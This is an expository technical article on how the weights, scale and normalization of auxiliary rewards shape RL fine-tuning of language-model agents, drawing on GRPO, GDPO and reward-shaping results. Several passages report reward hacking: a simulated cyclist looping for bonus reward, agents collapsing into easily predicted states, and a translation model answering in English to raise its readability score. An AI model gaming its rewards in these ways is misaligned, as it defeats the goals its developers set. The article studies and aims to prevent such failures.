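# Setting the Weights of Auxiliary Rewards in Agent Training from Human Feedback

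## Primary rewards, auxiliary rewards and the weighted sum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. The model produces responses, a scoring system scores each one, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use RLHF on chat models and on agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and call tools such as a search engine or a customer database.

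Developers usually want an agent to solve its task, but they also want short answers, valid formatting, safe behavior and satisfied users. They commonly give each goal its own reward and add the rewards up. The signal for the main goal is the primary reward, and any other signal is an auxiliary reward. Each auxiliary reward is multiplied by a number, called its weight, before it is added. Different weights can produce models that behave differently from the same data, and theory does not supply the right values. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes the choice as "often subjective" and warns that poor weights lead to unwanted solutions.

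### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response. In each training cycle, the algorithm uses the policy to sample complete responses to a batch of prompts. Each sample is called a rollout, and for an agent it is a whole task attempt, including tool calls. The algorithm scores each rollout and converts the score into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than the others it is compared with, or than a prediction of the usual score. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and repeats the cycle with the updated policy.

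Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the adjustment from a rule called REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. In its simplest form, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that response, and $A$ the advantage. The raw score could stand in place of $A$ and the formula would still be right on average. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average direction alone, since the probabilities of all responses always sum to one, and it makes the estimate much less noisy.

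Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard choice for RLHF, trains a second network to predict the score and clips each update to limit how much one batch can change the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network and compares several rollouts for the same prompt, normalizing their rewards within the group. With either method, adding a constant to every score for a prompt should in principle have no effect, because the update depends only on the differences between rollouts.

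### Scores from comparisons

A program can supply some scores, for instance by checking whether the agent really booked a refund. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to give a response a score. In the pipeline that Wang and colleagues describe, labelers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking breaks up into pairs: six pairs from four responses, thirty-six from nine. The developers then fit the scores $r$ to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952:

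$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. It is 50% when the two scores are equal, about 73% when $y_w$ scores 1 higher, and about 88% when it scores 2 higher. Fitting $r$ means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs in which people chose $y_w$, which makes the gap between scores larger the more labelers agree.

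The formula determines only the differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. These differences are measured in log-odds of winning a comparison. A length penalty is measured in tokens, and a format check returns 0 or 1, so a weight converts between units that have no natural relation.

A developer can also set a trade-off inside the reward model, before applying any weights. In a 2022 study summarized by Wang and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other, while a single model trained on both learned both. In the combined model, the mixture of data acts as a weight, but it is harder to see than an explicit one.

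### The total reward

With several signals in play, the quantity that training maximizes, on average over prompts and responses, is

$$R = r_{\text{primary}} + \sum_i w_i\, r_i - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is largest for text that the reference model would almost never produce. It is included because reward models are fallible. In the same 2022 study, Anthropic split its comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed early on but diverged at high reward, where the model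 used for training overrated the policy.

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include such a penalty. Its coefficient is a weight like the others, and an automatic rule can adjust it during training. OpenAI's InstructGPT had another term, with its own coefficient, that rewarded the model for keeping ordinary pretraining text probable. The developers added it after scores on public language benchmarks dropped.

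Lambert also derives the policy that maximizes the total exactly. Writing $S$ for the rewards without the penalty, $S = r_{\text{primary}} + \sum_i w_i r_i$, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(S(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

So doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. This matters when comparing published weights, because conventions differ. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), for example, gives every reward a weight and requires the weights to sum to one. In that convention, weights of 1 on the task and 0.75 on satisfaction become 0.57 and 0.43, and the optimum stays the same only if $\beta$ is also divided by 1.75.

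For chat models, the usual auxiliary rewards are a length penalty, a format check, a safety classifier's score and a prediction of how satisfied the user will be. Tool-using agents tend to also get a reward for well-formed tool calls, penalties for each call or step and for actions outside the agent's permissions, and sometimes a bonus for reaching a milestone. Fixed weights are common. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the added length penalty as the typical case, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) finds that most studies with several rewards reduce them to a single number by some method.

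### A support agent with two rewards

In a hypothetical example, a customer-support agent has a primary reward that scores whether a reply solves the customer's problem, and one auxiliary reward, the satisfaction rating that a reward model predicts. A customer writes that an appliance has stopped working. Reply A gives the full repair procedure in a dry, rather long message. Reply B is warm and quick, offers a voucher and covers only part of the repair. Reply A scores 0.9 on the task and 0.5 on satisfaction, while Reply B scores 0.6 on the task and 0.9 on satisfaction.

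Without the KL penalty, A totals $0.9 + 0.5w$ and B totals $0.6 + 0.9w$, where $w$ is the weight on satisfaction. The totals are equal when $0.3 = 0.4w$, or $w = 0.75$. The total is higher for A below that weight and for B above it.

The same switch occurs in the update. Suppose the algorithm samples one rollout of each reply and uses their mean reward as the baseline. A's advantage is +0.15 on the task and −0.20 on satisfaction, or $0.15 - 0.20w$ in total. At a weight of 0.5 the total is +0.05, so training makes A more likely. At a weight of 1 it is −0.05, so training makes A less likely. The sign changes at a weight of 0.75, which depends only on the differences between the replies' scores on each reward, so adding 10 to every satisfaction score would not change it.

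An invented reply, C, gives most of the repair in a friendly tone and scores 0.72 on the task and 0.70 on satisfaction.

| Reply (invented scores) | Task | Satisfaction | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.75 | Total at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.150 | 1.275 | 1.400 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.050 | 1.275 | 1.500 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.070 | 1.245 | 1.420 |

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates C, since A is less satisfying and B solves less of the problem. All three therefore lie on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. Yet no weight ranks C first, because C beats A only at weights above 0.9 and beats B only at weights below 0.6.

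On a plot of task score against satisfaction, each weight sets the slope of a straight line, and maximizing the total means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available point. C lies slightly inside the straight line that joins A and B, so it is never the last point touched, whatever the weight. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example from mining. One site yields the first mineral, another yields the second, and a third yields both in smaller amounts. An owner who wants to serve two kinds of client may well prefer the third site, even though no pair of mineral prices would make it the most profitable.

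### Whether the limit applies to language models

This is the usual objection to weighted sums, and papers on language models repeat it in strong terms. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes too general a claim about training when it states that fixed linear weights provably miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front and so yield worse policies.

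A language model samples its replies, so it can answer the same message sometimes with A and sometimes with B. If it sends each half the time, it averages 0.75 on the task and 0.70 on satisfaction, which dominates C. Any mixture with between 40% and 50% of A does at least as well as C on both measures. Allowing mixtures therefore takes C off the front and removes the dent.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general result that the set of achievable averages is convex, meaning it has no dents, when policies may act at random. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved a stronger result for problems with finitely many states and actions. In these problems the set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides, and maximizing weighted sums over all strictly positive weights finds every Pareto-optimal policy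 and no others. They also show that the result fails for deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation. Policies may need only a little randomness, however. For a related class of problems that measures long-run average cost, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a policy that randomizes in at most one state can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners of the front.

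The objection still holds in a narrower form. If a developer switches off sampling at deployment, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, the policy is deterministic and the dents return. A network with limited capacity, sharing its parameters across millions of prompts, may also be unable to represent the right mixture for each one. The 2025 paper on dynamic weighting points out that the mapping from parameters to outcomes is highly non-linear. That is a good reason to doubt that training will find the best mixture, but it does not create dents in the set of averages that an unrestricted policy could reach.

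A random policy may also be unacceptable in itself. The 2014 survey gives the example of clinical treatment, where choosing a patient's treatment at random may be inappropriate. For the support agent, it matters whether the company cares about averages or single tickets. If the company judges outcomes by the lower of the two scores, the half-and-half mixture, which averages 0.75 and 0.70, gets 0.70, the same as C. But each customer gets only one reply, worth 0.5 if it is A and 0.6 if it is B, so the average ticket scores 0.55 against C's 0.70. *gTLO* (2022), a paper on non-linear methods, formally distinguishes scoring the average outcome from averaging the scores of outcomes. The two are equal for a weighted sum but generally differ for non-linear scoring.

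Even when mixing is acceptable, the weight controls it poorly. At a weight of exactly 0.75, A, B and every mixture of them tie, but a slight change in either direction makes the optimum all A or all B. Qiu and colleagues consider this the main weakness of weighted sums for random policies. They prefer the Tchebycheff rule, which multiplies each goal's shortfall from its best attainable score by a weight and minimizes the largest result. With equal weights and no mixing, the rule selects C, whose worst shortfall is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for B and 0.40 for A. With mixing, it selects A about 43% of the time, and that share changes gradually with the weights.

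In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty makes the jump more gradual, because the optimal policy in Lambert's formula stays random. If we assume, for illustration, that the three replies are equally likely under the reference model and that $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy sends A 55% of the time at a satisfaction weight of 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 20% at 1. It sends C about a quarter of the time at all three weights, although no weight ranks C first.

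### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

The satisfaction reward changes which reply is best once its weight is large enough. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a class of added rewards that never does so at any weight. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of giving a learner extra rewards along the way to guide it towards a distant goal.

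Auxiliary rewards can cause unintended behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment that rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. In his simplified version, every step carries a penalty of 1, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a net reward of $2 - 1 = 1$, so the agent can keep accumulating reward by repeating the loop.

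The remedy is to take the bonus back on the way out. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state of the task a number, and add to every step from state $s$ to state $s'$ the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, which language-model training often sets to 1. The cyclist now gains 3 going forward and loses 3 going back, and the loop costs 2, exactly as it did without any bonus.

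In tasks of finite length with $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel when the added rewards are summed over a rollout, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the policy does not affect the starting state $s_0$. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this form of the result for agents built on language models, showing that the shaped objective equals the original one minus a constant that is the same for every policy. Multiplying the potential by a weight multiplies this constant by the same weight, so the ranking of policies does not change, with or without a KL penalty.

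For the support agent, a hypothetical potential could be 0 when the ticket opens, 0.2 once the agent has confirmed the account, 0.5 once it has found the fault, and 0 again when the ticket closes. The shaping rewards are then +0.2, +0.3 and −0.5, which sum to zero, as they would for an agent that skips the account check. Shaping therefore changes only the timing of the signal, which can help an algorithm that assigns credit step by step but not one that compares only the total rewards of rollouts for the same prompt. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* cite a 2003 result that adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates brings the same benefits as shaping.

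Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. Predicted satisfaction is not a difference of potentials, yet reply A remains the best up to a weight of 0.75. A small weight on such a reward can be harmless, but someone has to check it for the task at hand.

Most auxiliary rewards in use are not potential-based shaping rewards. Many of them score a finished reply, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in episodes of finite length the potential must be zero at every final state. If the whole reply counts as a single step, the only shaping reward left is a constant for each prompt, which the baseline removes. Step-by-step bonuses usually don't qualify because nothing forces them to take the form of a potential difference,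 as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains for reward functions written by a language model. A one-off bonus for a milestone can change which course of action earns the most reward, and a bonus that recurs at every step can favour long attempts and late endings.

A developer adds a length penalty so that a shorter reply will beat a longer one that would otherwise have won. A guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same would rule that out.

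## How scale, normalization and difficulty change what a weight does

A length penalty works only if it can outweigh the other rewards, and that depends on more than its weight. A reward that hardly varies between rollouts adds little to the advantage even at a high weight, so a reward with a low weight can dominate if it varies widely. GRPO also rescales the total reward before using it, and in some groups of rollouts this cancels the weight altogether.

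### Effective influence

Take a primary reward $r_1$ and an auxiliary reward $r_2$ with weight $w$. Their standard deviations, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, measure how widely each reward varies between rollouts for the same prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, from −1 to 1. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 + w r_2) = \sigma_1^2 + w^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

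The last term belongs to both rewards. If each gets half of it, the auxiliary reward's share of the variance, its effective influence, is

$$I_2 = \frac{w^2\sigma_2^2 + w\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + w^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

and the primary reward supplies the rest. With more than two rewards, the share of reward $k$ is $w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$, where $R$ is the total, and the shares still add up to one.

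Suppose the support agent's correctness reward has a standard deviation of 2, its format reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and both have a weight of 1. Their variances are 4 and 0.25, so if the rewards are uncorrelated, correctness contributes 94% of the total reward's variance and format contributes 6%. Format would need a weight of 4 to contribute half.

Correlation changes these figures. At $\rho = 0.5$, format's share rises to 14%, because well-formatted replies also tend to be correct. At $\rho = -0.5$, the share falls to about −8%. A negative share means that rollouts with higher totals have worse formatting on average, so training tends to worsen formatting even though the format reward has a positive weight. In this example, the share stays negative until the weight exceeds 2.

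*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for GRPO. As group size grows, the correlation between one reward and the advantage approaches the sum of that reward's variance and its covariances with the other rewards, divided by the product of its standard deviation and the total reward's standard deviation. For the uncorrelated rewards above, this gives 0.97 for correctness and 0.24 for format.

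Only differences between rollouts for the same prompt matter, so a reward can vary widely across the dataset and still have little influence. In an invented example, predicted satisfaction ranges from 0.2 for angry customers to 0.9 for cheerful ones, but the scores for different replies to the same customer differ by only 0.05.

### What GRPO divides out

For a group of $G$ rollouts with totals $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, GRPO computes the advantage of rollout $j$ as

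$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor multiplies the numerator and the standard deviation alike, so apart from $\epsilon$ the factor cancels. Weights of 1 and 0.5 therefore produce the same advantages as weights of 2 and 1. So Lambert's equivalence between doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ does not hold under GRPO, where doubling the rewards leaves the KL penalty as strong as before.

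The division also discards the size of the differences within a group. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that with two rollouts, the advantages depend only on which rollout has the higher reward. If the group consists of the support agent's replies A and B, satisfaction weights of 0 and 0.74 give exactly the same advantages, and a weight of 0.76 reverses them.

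With all three replies in the group and a weight of 0.75, A and B each total 1.275 and C totals 1.245. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. C trails by only 0.03 but gets the most negative advantage possible in a group of three. The replies' differences on the two rewards nearly cancel in the total, so GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) describe this as one of two causes of instability when rewards share a denominator. The other is that the reward with the largest scale dominates the denominator.

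Several other papers object to dividing by the group's standard deviation even when there is only one reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group that scores 0, 0.5 and 1 with one that scores 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives both groups practically the same advantages, although the first shows a much larger difference in quality. In a diagnostic run, training improved faster and peaked higher when the paper subtracted only the mean and multiplied by a fixed factor of 6. The paper considers the division reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards, but even there it can give rare passes very large advantages. If one rollout in sixteen passes, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 for each passing rollout when eight pass. *TRiMS* (2026) links this amplification to unstable training under strict length limits and divides by the standard deviation of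 the whole batch instead. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in the update that grows as the variance of the rewards for a prompt shrinks.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) changes only the denominator, replacing covariances with correlations so that a reward with a large scale cannot dominate the denominator. This changes how strongly each prompt counts in the update but not the balance between rewards within a group, since every rollout in the group still has the same divisor.

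### When every rollout fails the task

On a hard task, every rollout in a group may fail, so the primary reward is the same for all of them and drops out of the advantage. If each total is a constant plus $w r_2$, GRPO's advantage becomes

$$A_j \approx \frac{w\,(r_{2,j} - \bar r_2)}{w\,\sigma_2} = \frac{r_{2,j} - \bar r_2}{\sigma_2},$$

which does not contain the weight. The auxiliary reward supplies all of the signal in that group, however small its weight, as long as its variation is large compared with $\epsilon$.

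Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on agents that carry out household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next. It gained a small reward when its prediction score rose and lost the same amount when the score fell. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on this prediction reward. At all three weights, the advantages reached about ±7 to ±9, with no trend across the tenfold range, and the success rate ended at 1% or lower. Training with the prediction reward drove agents into states where they could predict their next observation almost perfectly.

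The prediction reward resembles potential-based shaping, and over a whole attempt it adds up to no more than its weight. Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not cover it, because the potential depends on the policy's own predictions, but Wang traced the collapse to the normalization. In that implementation, GRPO pools the step rewards from four attempts, up to 200 values, and divides by their standard deviation, so the bound on the sum does not prevent the collapse. Removing only that division brought success back to the level of training without the extra reward. Skipping groups in which every attempt failed helped less and left success 9.9 points lower.

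A penalty for invalid actions also varied within the failing groups, and Wang did not log how much each term contributed to the spread. The evidence against the prediction reward therefore comes from control runs that had the same penalty and never collapsed.

### Normalizing each reward first

If the trouble comes from adding rewards with different spreads, one remedy is to put them on a common scale before adding them. Ichihara and colleagues did so in MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results with equal weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, added explicit weights and a second normalization. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), has three steps after the algorithm has scored the rollouts:

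1. For each reward $k$, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation: $A_j^{(k)} = (r_{k,j} - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$.
2. Apply the weights and add: $S_j = \sum_k w_k A_j^{(k)}$.
3. Normalize $S_j$ over all rollouts in the batch, by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation.

The third step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. In Liu and colleagues' tests, training without it occasionally failed to converge.

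The main example for GDPO uses two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The first rollout earns neither reward. If the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1), and if it earns both, they are (0, 2). GRPO assigns advantages of (−0.71, +0.71) in both cases. After GDPO's second step, the advantages are (−0.71, +0.71) in the first case and (−1.41, +1.41) in the second, where the second rollout scores higher on both rewards. The batch step scales the two groups by the same factor, so a rollout that earns both rewards keeps its larger advantage.

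Another of their examples fails. Three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's are also all zero, contrary to what they write. The second reward is one minus the first, so after normalization the two are negatives of each other and cancel.

Liu and colleagues also count how many distinct advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores by proving that, when the competing rollouts are held fixed, GRPO's advantage depends on a rollout's rewards only through their sum. This is a defect only if the weights are wrong, because if they express exactly what the developer wants, two rollouts with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage.

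Within a group, GDPO is also a weighted sum, but with weights of $w_k/\sigma_k$ instead of $w_k$. It therefore recomputes the relative weights of the rewards for every prompt, instead of keeping them fixed as the developer set them. For a group of replies A and B, this raises the satisfaction weight at which the two replies tie from 0.75 to 1.

Even after normalization, an auxiliary reward's weight differs from its share of influence. With two uncorrelated rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1, an auxiliary weight of 1 gives a share of 50%, 0.75 gives 36%, 0.5 gives 20% and 0.25 gives 6%.

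### Tests of per-reward normalization

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, with four rollouts per prompt. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored whether the model called the right tools with the right parameters. The other was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 if not. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, and averaged the results over five training runs.

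| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO's gains are modest, especially on the larger model. The 0% result is more surprising, because removing the same division rescued Wang's agents. Liu and colleagues take it as a sign of instability, but the ranges of the rewards suggest another explanation. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not change the balance of rewards within a group, but it enlarges the advantages in groups where correctness is nearly tied and the responses differ mainly in formatting. Without the division, those groups have little influence compared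 with groups whose correctness scores differ by several points. The models may have learned their format through the same amplification that ruined the household agents. If so, whether the division helps depends on whether the developer wants to amplify the minor reward.

Ichihara and colleagues found a clearer failure of plain GRPO in translation. They trained small models with one reward for accuracy, measured by the automatic metric BLEURT, and another for readability. When one model was trained to translate into Japanese, its readability score varied more than its accuracy score throughout training. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned under GRPO to raise its readability score by answering in English. When translating into Chinese, the same model answered in another language 14.7% of the time before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

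Ichihara and colleagues also tried repairing the reward itself by adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text. GRPO's rate of wrong-language output fell to 1.2%, and its win rate against the untrained model, as judged by another language model, rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. This closed most of the gap with MO-GRPO, which reached 74.0% with the same penalty. They did not confirm these win rates with human evaluation.

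Later projects that adopted per-reward normalization mostly report gains over a plain weighted sum. Chen and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on questions about images by an average of 2%. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combined a human-preference reward for generated images with a pass-or-fail checklist of the prompt's requirements. Training on either reward alone lowered the other score, while training on both with GDPO raised both.

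Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured the imbalance directly in *Two is better than one*. They trained models without correct answers, using two internal signals as rewards: agreement among sampled answers and the model's confidence in its own tokens. When they added the rewards before normalizing, confidence dominated the update by about an order of magnitude and agreement had almost no effect. Normalizing each reward first reduced the imbalance, but training still degenerated at around step 240 without a further restraint on the policy. Both rewards were flawed measures of correctness, and balancing them better could not fix that.

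### Weights on an easy reward

Liu and colleagues then tested whether lowering a weight gives a goal lower priority. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics with two rewards. One gave 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and varied the length weight. For AIME 2024, a difficult competition exam, the table gives accuracy and, after the slash, the share of responses over the limit. The last two columns use a conditioned length reward, which is given only when the answer is also correct.

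| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the length limit. With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made this more frequent, and even then more than 95% of responses stayed within the limit. Accuracy was below its starting level in all eight runs with this reward.

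Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty. A model can learn to stop early much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. In the training curves of a smaller 1.5B model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Once a reward saturates like this, it varies little and so contributes little to the advantage.

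A calculation of expected rewards, ignoring normalization and the KL penalty, also explains why the larger weights gave such similar results. Suppose the model solves a given problem with probability $p_{\text{short}}$ if it stays within the limit and $p_{\text{long}}$ if it does not. A short attempt earns $p_{\text{short}} + w$ on average and a long one $p_{\text{long}}$. The short attempt earns more whenever

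$$p_{\text{long}} - p_{\text{short}} < w.$$

At a weight of 0.5, exceeding the length limit increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.75 by more than 75. Extra length probably helps that much on few problems, so the two weights lead to nearly the same behavior. At 0.25 the threshold is 25 points, which extra length can reach on more problems. On a problem that the model never solves, a short wrong answer gets a higher reward than a long one at every positive weight.

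### Conditioned rewards

To take away this incentive, a developer can make the easier reward depend on the harder one. Given a primary reward $r_1$, an auxiliary reward $r_2$ and a threshold $t$, the conditioned reward is

$$\tilde r_2 = \begin{cases} r_2, & \text{if } r_1 \ge t,\\ 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In Liu and colleagues' version, $\tilde r_2$ is 1 if the response is correct and has at most 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise, so a short wrong answer receives no reward. A short attempt receives $p_{\text{short}}(1+w)$ on average, where $p_{\text{short}}$ is its chance of success. At a weight of 1, it has a higher expected reward than a long attempt only if it is more than half as likely to succeed. At a weight of 0.25, it must be more than 80% as likely. Suppose the model solves a problem 50% of the time with a long response and 10% of the time with a short one. At a weight of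 0.5, an ordinary length reward gives the short attempt an expected total of 0.6, higher than the long attempt's 0.5, but conditioning the reward on correctness reduces the short attempt's total to 0.15.

The results fit this account. At a weight of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, which is easier, only 1.4% of responses exceeded the limit. Conditioning therefore relaxed the limit mostly on harder problems, which needed longer responses. Under GRPO, the same change raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of responses over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. Averaged over five benchmarks, GDPO's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, while GRPO's stayed at 68.3%.

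Liu and colleagues conclude that conditioning the length reward makes the weights more predictable. This is true of GRPO, whose violations on AIME rise steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight falls. For GDPO, almost all of the increase comes between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, and the violation rates at the three lower weights differ by less than one percentage point. A developer using GDPO would still have little control over response length by adjusting the weight among those lower values.

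Conditioning can also favor compromises that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose the company gives the satisfaction reward only when the task score is at least, say, 0.7. Reply B scores 0.6 on the task, so it gets no satisfaction reward. At a weight of 1, A totals 1.40, B 0.60 and C 1.42, so C ranks first, which no weight could achieve in the plain sum.

The threshold also causes problems. A reply that scores 0.69 on the task gets no satisfaction reward, while one that scores 0.71 gets all of it, so a small error in the reward model's score can change the reward a lot. If the agent rarely passes the threshold early in training, the auxiliary reward supplies almost no signal. Unlike a hard limit, a conditioned reward doesn't guarantee any particular rate of success on either goal.

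Developers have made rewards conditional on things other than correctness. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn recorded notes into music programs, with one reward for faithful sound and one for readable code. A program that did not run received a fixed penalty on both rewards. For image captions, Ye and colleagues rewarded good language only when a caption's length was within set bounds relative to a reference caption. They chose this over a gradual length penalty, which they expected to narrow the model's exploration too early.

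### Where per-reward normalization fails

Dividing each reward by its own spread makes small differences look large. Suppose two support replies score 0.9 and 0.6 on solving the customer's problem but 0.70 and 0.71 on predicted satisfaction (invented scores). In a plain sum with equal weights, the first reply scores higher by 0.29. GDPO scales both differences to the same size, so the 0.01 gap in satisfaction, which may be only noise in the reward model, cancels the 0.3 gap in solving the problem. If satisfaction has the larger weight, the second reply scores higher.

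A reward's wide spread can also come from noise, and then normalization helps. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 options, using three rewards that measured the same underlying quality with very different amounts of noise. The noisiest reward dominated GRPO's advantages and obscured the more precise ones, so MO-GRPO found a better policy faster. A reward's spread therefore does not show how much influence the reward should have.

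Giving every reward the same spread also lowers the primary reward's share of the variance each time a developer adds another reward. With five uncorrelated rewards at equal weights, correctness, the primary reward, supplies 20% of the variance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, records four attempts at this kind of normalization, none of which beat a baseline that made the auxiliary rewards depend on correctness. It attributes the first failure, which used five separately normalized rewards, to this dilution. The runs were not a controlled comparison, and one of them ran out of memory. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, a 2026 paper on caregiver agents, similarly objects that GDPO treats safety as just one of five rewards.

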